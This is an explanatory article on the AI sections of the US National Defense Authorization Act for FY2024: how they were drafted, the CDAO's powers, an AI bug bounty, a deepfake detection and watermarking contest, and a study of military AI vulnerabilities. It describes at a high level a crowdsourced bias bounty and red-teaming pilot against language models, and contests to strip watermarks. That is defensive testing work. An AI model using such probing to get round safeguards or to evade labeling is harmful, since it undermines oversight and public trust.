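# The artificial intelligence provisions of the US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024

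## How Congress wrote the AI provisions

President Joe Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024 (Public Law 118-31), a US defense policy law, on 22 December 2023. Most of it concerns pay, ships, aircraft and construction, but a small part concerns artificial intelligence. Congress told the Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, to pay outsiders for finding flaws in AI models, to hold a contest for tools that detect and watermark AI-generated content, to study the weak points of military AI, and to write plans for adopting AI across the department. Other sections gave AI tasks to the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The main group of AI sections applies mostly to government rather than private companies, according to ETO's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*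 (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University catalogue of AI laws.

### The yearly defense bill

A National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorizes spending for the DoD and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programs. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each draft a version, usually in early summer. Fiscal year 2024 was the 63rd consecutive year for which Congress enacted an NDAA, according to *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity* (McGarry, 2024), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

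Because of that record, members of Congress use the bill to pass unrelated measures. Most bills in Congress die, but the NDAA is one of the few that almost certainly will not. *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research center, calls it "must-pass" legislation. The bill therefore includes provisions from committees that do not deal with the armed forces. The Senate's 2023 version also set policy for the State Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary in LegiList's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*. This practice is why the act created an AI post at the State Department.

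An NDAA generally provides no money. An authorization permits a program and sets its rules, while an appropriation, which Congress passes in a separate law, lets an agency commit funds. A statute requires Congress to authorize defense programs each year before funding them, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has concluded that ignoring the requirement has "no practical consequences" because the appropriation is still valid. McGarry therefore treats an authorized amount as an indicator of what Congress wants, not as a minimum or maximum for funding. The 2024 act authorized $874.2 billion, the amount Biden had requested.

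Defense authorization and appropriations bills differed widely in 2023 on funding for the DoD's AI office. The administration requested $615.2 million for the office's largest development line. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023), a running list kept for the Federation of American Scientists, records four different figures from Congress. The House defense bill authorized $570.2 million, with $40 million of the cut attributed to "insufficient justification", and the Senate defense bill authorized the full request. The Senate's appropriators offered $246.0 million, mostly because they moved money to other budget lines, among them a new initiative called Alpha-1, for which neither defense bill had authorized anything. The House appropriations bill provided $704.5 million. The defense bills alone were therefore a poor guide to what the office would get. The same caution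 applies to every AI program in the act, because ordering a program to start does not fund it.

### The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer

The DoD's AI office is that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The abbreviation CDAO refers to both the officer and the office, which is responsible for speeding up the department's use of data, analytics and AI. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the office's creation in a memorandum of 8 December 2021. It opened on 1 February 2022 and reached full operation that June. It absorbed several existing bodies, of which the best known was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up in 2018 as the department's first central AI organization.

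The CDAO was about a year and a half old when Congress took up the 2024 bill, and the law did not yet fully reflect the merger. Sec. 1541 of the enacted law still deals with contracting powers that Congress had given to the director of the old center, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. Both chambers nonetheless made the new office their default choice for AI work in that summer's proposals.

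### The House bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill, H.R. 2670, on 21 June 2023 by 58 votes to 1. The committee had considered over 760 amendments and adopted 731 of them, according to a booklet on the website of Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican (not Mike Rogers of Alabama, who chaired the committee). With so many amendments adopted, a modest AI proposal did not need many supporters.

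The AI provisions in the committee's bill were mostly about management. One section required the CDAO to develop a process, with clear standards, for judging whether the department's AI was working responsibly, and to correct the technology where it was not. Another would have raised the CDAO's yearly contracting authority from $75 million to $125 million and extended it from 2025 to 2029. Kaushik and colleagues also listed a department-wide scheme for classifying autonomous capabilities, a study of whether to build one central platform for developing and testing autonomy software, an intellectual property strategy for buying new technology, and a pilot program on aerial refueling.

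The full House debated the bill from 12 to 14 July, adopted 352 more amendments and passed it by 219 to 210. The bill had earlier had near-unanimous support, but almost all Democrats voted no after Republicans added amendments on abortion travel, transgender health care and diversity programs. AI had little to do with the change.

### The Senate bill and the "Group of Four"

The Senate Armed Services Committee worked largely behind closed doors and approved its own bill, S. 2226, by 24 to 1. Its AI sections covered generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, more extensively than the House's did. The committee proposed the contest for detection and watermarking tools. It also proposed a broad review of the DoD's 2018 AI strategy, with new guidance on matters such as ethical principles, bias and the cybersecurity of generative AI. A smaller proposal was a course on digital content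 provenance, the record of where a picture or recording comes from, to help the department's media staff deal with deepfakes.

More came on the Senate floor, where debate ran from 19 to 27 July. Senators adopted far fewer amendments than the House, 121 out of more than 944. Among them was a package labelled "AI, Group of Four", which DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* described. The four were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then leading the Senate's bipartisan work on AI. Their measures stand side by side in the Senate bill:

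- Sec. 6096 told the regulators of the financial industry to report on how the industry and the regulators themselves use AI, and how they should.
- Sec. 6097 told the CDAO to develop a bug bounty for AI models that the DoD was building into its operations. A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.
- Sec. 6098 told the CDAO to study the vulnerabilities of military AI. The office would have to work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Energy Department and the White House science office, among others.
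- Sec. 6099 told the secretary of defense to report on ways to improve data sharing across the department.

Two of the four thus landed on the CDAO, and one had nothing to do with defense at all.

The Senate passed S. 2226 on 27 July by 86 to 11. It then took up the House's H.R. 2670, replaced the whole text with its own, and passed that too. This routine step meant that both chambers had passed different versions of the same bill, as a conference requires. It is also why the final law has the bill number H.R. 2670, although much of its AI language came from S. 2226.

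### The conference and the final votes

A conference committee is a temporary panel of members from both chambers who negotiate a single text. Congress had settled the two previous NDAAs informally, without one. In 2023 the House voted 393 to 27 on 19 September to go to conference, and the Senate agreed by 90 to 8 on 15 November. The chambers named 71 representatives and 25 senators as negotiators. They held only one open meeting, on 29 November, so very little of the bargaining over AI can have happened in public. On 6 December they filed the conference report, with a joint explanatory statement that explains what became of each chamber's provisions.

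Neither chamber can amend a conference report. The Senate approved the report on H.R. 2670 by 87 to 13 on 13 December. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2670* (2023) shows that Mike Rogers moved to suspend the rules in the House the next day. That procedure limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, which the House exceeded with a vote of 310 to 118. Biden signed the act eight days later, 82 days into the fiscal year it covered, which is about average for recent years.

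The final margins don't measure support for the AI sections, because members cast a single vote on a text that also covered a 5.2 percent military pay raise, aid to Ukraine and submarine sales to Australia. The amendment stage provides slightly better evidence. A bipartisan group of four senators, including the majority leader, sponsored the Senate package, and the AI sections caused far less conflict than the House's social amendments.

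### Where each section came from

Most of the enacted AI sections have the same subject, and often nearly the same title, as an earlier provision in the lists that Kaushik and colleagues compiled in July 2023. More of these earlier provisions came from the Senate than from the House.

| Enacted section | Subject | Forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| 346 | AI for aerial refueling | House committee bill |
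| 350 | AI and automation in shipyards | Senate committee bill, Sec. 332 |
| 1521 | Control of DoD data; CDAO Governing Council | Unclear: in neither July list |
| 1523 | CDAO's management of data | Senate committee bill, Sec. 1605 |
| 1541 | AI contracting authority | House committee bill, Sec. 827 |
| 1542 | AI bug bounty | Senate floor, Sec. 6097; also the House, according to Akin Gump |
| 1543 | Detection and watermarking contest | Senate committee bill, Sec. 218 |
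| 1544 | AI plans, strategies and guidance | Senate committee bill, Sec. 222 |
| 1545 | Study of AI vulnerabilities | Senate floor, Sec. 6098 |
| 6303 | State Department Chief AI Officer | Senate bill, Sec. 6303 |

Published accounts differ on the origin of only one provision, the bug bounty. DefenseScoop called it a Senate-proposed program, while Akin Gump wrote that both bills contained it. The Senate bill certainly did, and the House bill probably did too. The July list shows no bug bounty in the House bill, but it covers the text that came out of committee, before the House adopted its 352 floor amendments. DefenseScoop was covering the Senate package and had no particular reason to mention a matching House provision. Neither source contradicts Akin Gump, which was going through the final bill section by section.

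The origin of Sec. 1521 is less clear. Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023), published on the day of the House's final vote, listed the section's new Governing Council among the bill's most notable AI provisions, but the council appears in neither chamber's July list. A House floor amendment could have introduced it, or the negotiators could have assembled it from parts of other sections.

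Some proposals survived in another form. The House proposed an intellectual property strategy for buying new technology, and the final act instead created a pilot program to test "innovative" intellectual property strategies in acquisition programs. The House's process for checking responsible use of AI also survived, since the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2024 National Defense Authorization Act* includes a process to assess whether the department's use of AI is ethical and responsible. The summary also includes the Senate's course on content provenance.

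Three minor sections in the table need only a brief description. Sec. 346 provides for a pilot program in which the CDAO, the DoD's acquisition chief and the Air Force examine using AI to plan aerial refueling and fuel supply where an enemy can disrupt both. Sec. 350 calls for a strategy and an assessment on using automation and AI to make Navy shipyards more efficient; it was already in the contents list of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY24 NDAA Bill Text*. Sec. 6303 creates a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer at the State Department, who may also serve as its Chief Data Officer, to oversee the department's adoption of AI and advise the secretary of state on using it in diplomacy.

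### What fell out

Of the "Group of Four" measures, the bug bounty and the vulnerability study became law as Secs. 1542 and 1545. The other two, reports on financial services and data sharing, probably did not become separate sections. ETO's summary of the act's AI subtitle covers the bug bounty, the contest, the guidance and the vulnerability study, but neither report.

The absence of the financial report, Sec. 6096, from the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary suggests but does not show that it was dropped. An order to banking and market regulators would have belonged in one of the act's non-defense divisions, which the committee deliberately left out of the summary. Negotiators could also have dropped the provision easily, since the conference was chiefly between the two Armed Services Committees, and neither oversees those regulators. The data-sharing report, Sec. 6099, is a defense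 matter but is also missing from the summary. It overlaps with the two enacted sections on DoD data, so the negotiators may have thought it redundant.

Section 1087 of the House bill also dealt with AI, covering the DoD's compliance with GAO's recommendations on the subject. GAO cannot compel agencies to act, so a statute would have given its findings some force. The Senate committee's summary of the final act does not list the section among the AI items, which suggests it was dropped. But the summary also omits the refueling pilot and the shipyard strategy, both of which became law. Section 1087 was probably dropped too, though the evidence is weaker than for the Senate's two reports.

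## The bug bounty, the detection and watermarking contest, and the vulnerability study

The public record on sections 1542, 1543 and 1545 is thin, although each gave the DoD a specific task with a deadline and so should be easier to check than most of the act. Congress told the department to report mainly through briefings to the congressional defense committees (the Armed Services Committees and the defense appropriators of both chambers), and briefings rarely produce a published document.

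### The bug bounty

Sec. 1542 gave the CDAO 180 days, until 19 June 2024, to develop a bug bounty for "foundational artificial intelligence models" that the DoD was integrating into its missions and operations. In the text that ETO reproduces, the officer "shall develop" the program but only "may carry out" the program, so the officer could comply without ever running it. Development was also "subject to the availability of appropriations", which excused the office if it had no money for the work.

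The act defines a foundational model as one that is generative and "adaptive", has learned from a wide range of unlabeled data, and can do different tasks "with minimal fine-tuning". Unlabeled data is material, such as ordinary web text, to which nobody has attached correct answers. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training that fits a model to a particular job. The large language models behind chatbots clearly qualify. The definition excludes a program that only recognizes vehicles in drone footage and was trained on pictures that people have tagged, although the military has used such programs for longer. Congress set no threshold for size or computing power and did not say how much fine-tuning is "minimal".

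The secretary of defense must ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the DoD's contracts allow for participation in the bounty. Without this, a company's terms of use might forbid outsiders to attack its product. But under a rule of construction, a clause limiting how the law may be interpreted, nothing in the provision requires the DoD to use any foundational model, or to run the bounty as a condition of integrating one. The department could therefore put a chatbot into service without first letting outsiders test it.

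Such a bounty is also harder to run than an ordinary one, such as CDAO's existing program, described on its web page *Hack the Pentagon*. A good report on a software bug gives the steps to reproduce it, such as sending a certain input to a certain server, which then returns data the sender should not see. The owner repeats the steps, finds the faulty code and patches it.

Each of those stages is less clear with a language model. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt might produce a bad answer three times out of ten. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so no single line of code is at fault. The owner can retrain the model, filter its answers or add hidden instructions, but none of these reliably removes a flaw. People can also disagree about whether an answer is a flaw.

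### The bias bounty and the red-teaming pilot

The DoD ran a bounty on a language model in 2024, but it had started planning the exercise before Congress passed the act. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs* (2023) reported that the CDAO was looking for a vendor, with papers due on 21 July 2023, six days before the Senate passed its defense bill. The office wanted a company to recruit researchers, judge their submissions and eventually enable the DoD to run such programs itself.

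The bounty opened on 29 January 2024, 38 days after Biden signed the act. Two firms, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran it with $24,000 in total prize money, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). The department announced an end date of 27 February, though DefenseScoop noted that the event's website listed 11 March. Anyone could register, and entrants did not need to know how to code. They typed invented but plausible military tasks into a chat window and reported biased answers. The model was Meta's openly available Llama 2 70B, according to VOI's *US Department Of Defense Launches Bounty Program To Find Bias In AI*, which cited a video linked from the bounty page.

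Under the rules for entrants, the organizers paid only for bias in the legal sense, a disproportionate impact on a federally protected class, such as people of one sex, race or religion. The CDAO's 2023 call for vendors had described bias more broadly, as systematic errors that come from incorrect assumptions. A prompt that made the model write malware or invent a radio frequency would presumably not have earned a bounty.

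The fullest account is *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the first-place winner, a security researcher who writes as securingdev. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for a second round, where most of the money went to the top three. The winner submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women, gave human resources work to women and software work to men, and favored companies whose chief executives were men with English names. When asked to choose a diverse group for medical research, it tended to pick healthy young men.

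Much of the account is about disputes over which findings counted. The organizers had no agreed scheme for classifying findings. Reviewers rejected some early ones because the model had hedged with words like "might" or "likely", and rejected others after the client said, without further explanation, that it saw no bias in them. Some rules changed before the second round.

In response, the winner began recording repeated trials. In one, the model selected the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which securingdev said would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. The actual probability is far lower. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so if each were equally likely, the chance of nine further matches would be one in a billion. But repetition doesn't show bias, because a model that always gives the same answer will repeat a fair choice as consistently as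 a biased one. Showing bias requires changing a name or a sex while holding everything else fixed, which the winner also described doing.

The CDAO does not appear to have published official results. According to MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), the CDAO had promised a second bounty with another partner, BiasBounty.AI, but there is no clear public record of it. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025) mentioned one earlier exercise with a financial bounty, in "the spring of 2024". That was probably the first bounty, although the dates would fit the second slightly better.

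That release mainly described a larger exercise and did not mention payment for it. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise for the CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming program. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) dates the exercise to the fall of 2024. More than 200 military clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

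DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) describes some of the design. The participants were volunteers and worked with fictional patients. The organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias in the evaluation. A spokesperson later declined to name the models but said the findings included demographic bias. The DoD planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

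The total of 800 findings is hard to interpret. It averages about four per person, but the department did not say how many conversations these came from, how many were confirmed when checked, or how serious they were. With enough testers, a large count could come from a model that failed in one conversation in a thousand or from one that failed in half of them.

No official page appears to connect either exercise to Sec. 1542, and the department's release on the medical pilot does not mention the act. A link is still plausible because Congress did not define "bug bounty" and told the CDAO to brief the defense committees by 22 December 2024 on whatever bounty programs the officer "considers relevant". Both exercises had finished by then, so the officer could have cited them in the briefing. They fit the provision imperfectly, though. The bias bounty tested an open chatbot rather than a model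 that the DoD was known to be integrating, and the medical pilot examined prospective uses and seems to have paid nobody for findings.

### The detection and watermarking contest

Sec. 1543 required the secretary of defense to establish a contest called the "Generative AI Detection and Watermark Competition" within 270 days of enactment, by 17 September 2024. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering, not the CDAO, was to run it, and the authority to do so ended on 31 December 2025. Companies, universities, federally funded research centers and government agencies could all enter. The DoD had to brief Congress on the plan by 20 April 2024 and on results by 1 October each year, so the first results briefing could have been due two weeks after the contest began.

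The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the contest because of deepfakes, misinformation and malicious code. It argued that quickly identifying and labeling AI content would be critical for accountability and public trust, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators propose new DOD-led prize competition for tech to detect and watermark*. The article named Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, as a key proponent. The enacted law gives the contest a more military purpose, which is to support warfighting requirements and move working tools from prototype into production.

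The act defines detection as the "positive identification" that someone used generative AI to make a piece of content. A typical detector is a model trained on real and synthetic examples to tell them apart by statistical traces that people may not notice. It gives each new image a score, and the user sets the threshold above which it flags an image as synthetic. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine pictures.

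Watermarking begins with the generator. The act defines it as embedding data in content that attributes the content to generative AI. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups at each step, and the generator slightly favors one group. Someone with the key can later check whether the text contains noticeably more of the favored words than expected in ordinary writing. For images, the software changes pixels too slightly to see, in a pattern that a matching program can find.

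The committee's draft described watermarking as marking content already "detected" as AI-made. Congress dropped that word, and the final definition clearly covers marks that a generator adds while creating content. This is an improvement because a label that depends on a detector can be no more accurate than the detector.

Even a good detector's flags become unreliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 items, first in a test set that is half synthetic and then in a stream that is only 1% synthetic.

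| | Half synthetic | 1% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items | 5,000 | 100 |
| Synthetic items caught | 4,750 | 95 |
| Real items | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Real items wrongly flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 16% |

In the second stream, about five alarms in six would be false. For even half of them to be right, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. The detector would still be useful for a first pass, because only five of the 9,410 items it leaves unflagged are fake. But results from a contest scored on a balanced set would be a poor guide to how the winner would perform on real traffic.

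In a 2024 pilot study, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tested detectors on human and machine summaries of news articles. Its June 2025 report found the detectors still "reasonably effective" even as the machine summaries came to resemble human writing more closely, with large differences between systems (NIST, 2025). One measure was the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic text above a random human one. That measure does not depend on how common synthetic texts are, so a detector can do well on it and still raise mostly false alarms when synthetic texts are rare. Text generators have also improved since the study.

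Watermarks avoid some of this trouble because a mark inserted on purpose is easier to find than an accidental trace, but people can damage them. TRAILS's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* describes a December 2024 contest, led by University of Maryland researchers, in which entrants tried to remove marks from images. The organizers' report, *Erasing the Invisible*, treats such attacks as a way to develop sturdier marks. A more basic problem for the military is that a watermark exists only if whoever runs the generator adds it, and a hostile intelligence service making a fake video would not. Watermarking is therefore more useful for labeling the output of the DoD and cooperative companies than for catching an enemy.

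### Whether the DoD held the contest

In the defense act of December 2019, Congress had already directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to hold a competition for automatic deepfake detection with up to $5 million in cash prizes, as Nathan Strout reported for C4ISRNET. Sec. 1543 set no prize amount and relied on the DoD's general prize authority, section 4025 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. That authority covers procurement contracts as well as cash, which suits a contest meant to lead to production.

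Under that section a contest needs the approval of the under secretary for research and engineering to award any of the following:

- a prize worth more than $10 million
- more than $1 million in cash overall
- a purely nonmonetary prize worth more than $10,000

The limits would hardly have restricted this contest, since the same under secretary was to administer it. Funding was the more likely obstacle, because the act provided none.

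No public record of the contest has come to light, whether of its launch, its entrants or its winners. Missing records are often weak evidence about a defense program, but they are stronger evidence here because section 4025 requires a "widely-advertised solicitation of submissions", so a contest that followed the rules should have been easy to notice. The DoD probably never held it, at least not under the name Congress gave it.

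The nearest substitute came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which reports to the same under secretary. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluation (AI FORCE), a series of small public challenges, in March 2024, six months before the contest was due. The first challenge was to build models that distinguish fully synthetic images from authentic ones, including authentic images edited by ordinary means. A later one was to determine whether a face in an animated video was driven by the person shown or by someone else, and in August 2024 the challenges moved on to synthetic audio.

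AI FORCE looks like a separate effort. DARPA presented it as a way to pass on the results of Semantic Forensics, a research program on manipulated media that began in 2020, and did not mention the act. The challenges covered detection and attribution but not watermarking, which was half of what Congress had ordered. The contest's legal authority also did not determine how the challenges ended. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), Semantic Forensics concluded in September 2024, and the Digital Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit body, took over the challenges in March 2025 and planned to award research grants at academic conferences.

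The department also bought detection tools directly. Late in 2024 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave the AI company Hive a two-year, $2.4 million contract to detect fake video, images and audio. It chose Hive from 36 firms, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. A competitive purchase like this gets a prototype to users faster than a prize contest would, but it does not produce a public comparison of the competing tools.

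### The vulnerability study

Sec. 1545 required the secretary of defense to complete a study of AI-enabled military applications and send the defense committees a final report by 22 December 2024. The CDAO had to brief the committees on interim findings by 19 June 2024. Unlike the bounty, this work was mandatory at every stage.

Congress required the study to cover the research needed to make military AI explainable and interpretable, so that people can examine how a system reaches its results. The study also had to assess whether the DoD's testing and auditing of individual foundational models was adequate to assess them over time. For systems that support commanders' decisions, it had to consider whether they would survive in a contested environment, where an enemy is jamming or attacking them, and whether their outputs could be traced afterwards. Finally, it had to identify the DoD's existing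 test facilities and staff, and the research gaps that the department was underfunding.

Two of the questions went beyond testing single models. The first was about interactions between AI applications. For example, one program might summarize sensor reports, a second might rank threats from the summaries, and a third might propose a response. Each might pass its own tests, yet a small error in the first could grow in the later steps, and the final proposal would be worded just as confidently. The second question was about "increased agency", meaning systems that take more actions on their own. A person has time to notice a chatbot's bad answer, but a system that acts on its own answer may be several steps further on before anyone looks. In both cases, Congress wanted to know whether the DoD could still detect "emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which may not appear until the systems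 are in use.

It is unclear whether the DoD published its answers. The act required it to submit an unclassified report to the committees, with a classified annex if necessary. Secrecy rules do not forbid the release of an unclassified report, but the department had no duty to post it.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for binding rules on advanced AI, issued *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023) on the day of the House's final vote. In it, the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, welcomed the bug bounty and the contest as creative ways to use the private sector's expertise, but said the study would have "little positive effect" without robust action afterwards. The group urged Congress to use the next year's defense act to make the DoD prioritize buying more interpretable systems.

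The praise for the contest now looks misplaced because the DoD probably never held it. The criticism of the study was mostly fair. Sec. 1545 did not require the DoD to fix any weakness it found, although a list of unfunded research gaps could have helped the appropriators, who were among the report's recipients.

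## The Chief Digital and AI Officer and the orders on adopting AI

Besides the one-time bug bounty and contest, the act changed the CDAO's standing powers. Sec. 1521 gave the officer a council to chair and a right to other offices' data, Sec. 1523 added duties over data about foreign networks, and Sec. 1541 extended the officer's power to sign contracts. Sec. 1544 required the secretary of defense to complete fourteen tasks, mostly plans, policies and assessments, within four months.

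### The council and the data

On its face, Sec. 1521 gives the CDAO, a new office, sweeping power over DoD data. On the secretary's behalf, the CDAO "may access and control" any data that a component of the DoD collects, acquires, accesses or uses. A component is a military department, a Defense Agency or a combatant command (a headquarters that directs forces in one region or for one function).

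But the officer must use the power consistently with a section of the previous year's defense act, which appears in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official edition of the US Code. That section tells the deputy secretary to hold component heads accountable for sharing data under plans that both the component head and the deputy secretary have approved, so a reluctant service still has a say. Congress left the question of what happens when the CDAO wants data that a plan leaves out to guidance, which is one of the fourteen tasks in Sec. 1544.

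Sec. 1521 also created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council to oversee policy on the "responsible, coordinated, and ethical" use of data and AI. The CDAO heads it. The members are:

- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and policy
- the chief information officer
- the directors for cost analysis and for administration
- the Joint Staff's communications directorate
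- the acquisition chiefs of the military departments

Congress seems to have drafted the council's membership list in a hurry. The text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521* includes an under secretary for "Research and Evaluation", but the actual post is under secretary for research and engineering. More importantly, the under secretary for personnel has no seat, although the council must run an AI education program for the whole department. The list also omits the general counsel and the director of operational testing, although the council must issue guidance on ethics and bias.

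Most of the council's other duties involve coordination. It has to streamline the department's AI organization, set rules on access to data and models, and keep a scorecard on the "data decrees", five rules from a 2021 memorandum that include sharing data as widely as possible and listing it in a common catalog. The council reviews AI spending only as far as the CDAO thinks necessary, and the section doesn't let it stop a program. It has to meet only twice a fiscal year, which is too rarely to supervise individual systems. Its first report to the secretary and the defense committees was due on 19 June 2024, and further reports are due at least every 18 months. No report appears to be public.

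Sec. 1523, titled "Management of data assets", concerns only data on "foreign key terrain and relational frameworks in cyberspace", a phrase Congress did not define. Key terrain usually means the networks and machines that give an advantage to whoever controls them, and the relational frameworks are presumably the links among them. For example, an officer planning a cyber operation might want to know which exchange carries an enemy's military traffic and which company maintains that exchange.

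The CDAO had to take stock of such data across the department, plan how to improve it, make it available to the people who need it and use AI to analyze it. The officer also had to work with the DoD's privacy official to comply with the rules on data about people in the United States. The section does not authorize the DoD to acquire data, "including commercially available data", in any way the law does not already allow, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (2023). Lawmakers were probably worried that an office assembling a large store of data would buy it from brokers, whose files on foreigners may also cover Americans. The intelligence and defense committees both receive the twice-yearly briefings.

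### The contracting power

The CDAO inherited its contracting power from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Until 2021 the center could not buy anything in its own right. Its staff had repeatedly described the resulting difficulties, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). Congress then let the center's director act as the head of an agency for its purchases, up to a yearly limit. The table compares the original terms, from ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*, with the law as Sec. 1541 amended it.

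| | Original law, January 2021 | After Sec. 1541 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit on new contracts | $75 million | $75 million |
| Fiscal years | 2021 to 2025 | 2024 to 2029 |
| Staff | At least 10 full-time employees | At least 10 "at any given time" |
| Plan for Congress | 30 days before using the power | By 21 January 2024 |
| Demonstration for Congress | By 15 March 2022 | By 21 March 2024 |
| Last day for new contracts | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2029 |

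The House thus won its extension to 2029 but not its increase to $125 million, as the amended text on govinfo confirms. The final limit is only about an eighth of the administration's 2024 request for the CDAO's largest development line, so most of the office's money has to reach contractors some other way.

The new staffing rule closed a gap in the old wording, under which the DoD could have supplied ten people once and not replaced those who left. The ten must still come from the department's existing personnel, so the CDAO gained no new posts.

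The under secretary for acquisition, not the CDAO, had to write the plan for delegating and using the office's contracting power. The CDAO had to show Congress something that worked and had been bought with that power, list the related requirements and funding, and explain when other agencies' contracting powers might serve better. Congress may have wanted evidence that the office needed its own power. But it dropped the old condition that the DoD submit a plan before using the power, so a late plan would no longer hold up a purchase. It also failed to update a line that requires the plan to assess the office's workforce needs only "until September 30, 2025", four years before the extended power ends.

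### The fourteen tasks

Sec. 1544 combines two proposals. The fourteen tasks in subsection (a) resemble the Senate committee's review of AI strategy, and the process in subsection (b) resembles the House's plan for checking responsible use. That is probably why Akin Gump said the section was in both bills.

| Subject | What the secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| Strategy and metrics | Set procedures for reviewing the AI strategy; define the outcomes of plans on adoption, ethics and bias; issue guidance on accountability, with performance metrics; set a timeline for a common vocabulary |
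| Generative AI | Write a strategic plan for its development, use and cybersecurity, including a policy on using it and on defending against an enemy's use |
| Workforce | Assess the need for technical staff; assess basic AI training for everyone else |
| Data | Make sure the DoD sets up the AI data repositories that a 2021 law required; protect the intellectual property of companies that supply algorithms to them; issue guidance on the CDAO's control of data |
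| Security | Protect AI models and their data from tampering and theft; plan a defense against hostile AI |
| Commercial models | Identify relevant large language models and make them available, "as appropriate", on classified networks |
| Lethal planning | Clarify guidance on human oversight of algorithms that help generate offensive or lethal courses of action |

The secretary had to "develop and implement" the plans for protecting AI systems and for commercial models, but only "develop" the strategic plan for generative AI. The DoD could therefore satisfy that last order without carrying out the plan.

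The intellectual property task concerns the rights to a company's algorithm after the DoD trains it on military data. For example, a firm might supply a model for reading radar images, which the DoD then trains further on its own secret images. The improved version contains the work of both, and a contract signed before the training may not specify who can reuse it. Sec. 1544 required a policy for such cases but did not set its terms.

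Putting commercial models on classified networks mostly requires engineering work and security approvals. A commercial chatbot normally runs on its maker's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Classified networks are not connected to the internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside the network, provide the computing power to run it, and bring in each update. The maker may then see little of how people use the model, which makes the contract's terms more important.

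The task on lethal planning covers software that proposes actions, such as which targets to strike first and with which units. A separate DoD directive covers weapons that select targets themselves. Planning software can fall outside rules for weapons because a person still gives the order, but a commander with two minutes to choose among three machine-written plans may not be exercising much judgment. Congress told the secretary to clarify when and how people should intervene, but did not require that anyone approve a plan.

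### How a tool passes or fails

Subsection (b) is the part of Sec. 1544 most like regulation. The CDAO must choose an AI testing framework that puts the principles of responsible AI into practice. The DoD adopted five such principles in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department must then assess whether an AI technology complies, report and fix any that does not, and stop using it if the fixes fail.

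The requirement for "clear criteria" matters because the same program can comply or not depending on how the CDAO words the test. Suppose a program that predicts which helicopter gearboxes are about to fail is tested on 200 faulty ones and catches 181, or 90.5%. It passes if the criterion is to catch 90% overall. But it fails if the criterion is 90% in every climate where crews use it, because it caught only 18 of the 30 gearboxes from desert bases, or 60%.

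If it fails, its developers add maintenance records from desert bases, retrain it and test it again. It complies and stays in use if it now catches 28 of the 30, but if it catches only 20, the repair has failed and the DoD must discontinue the program.

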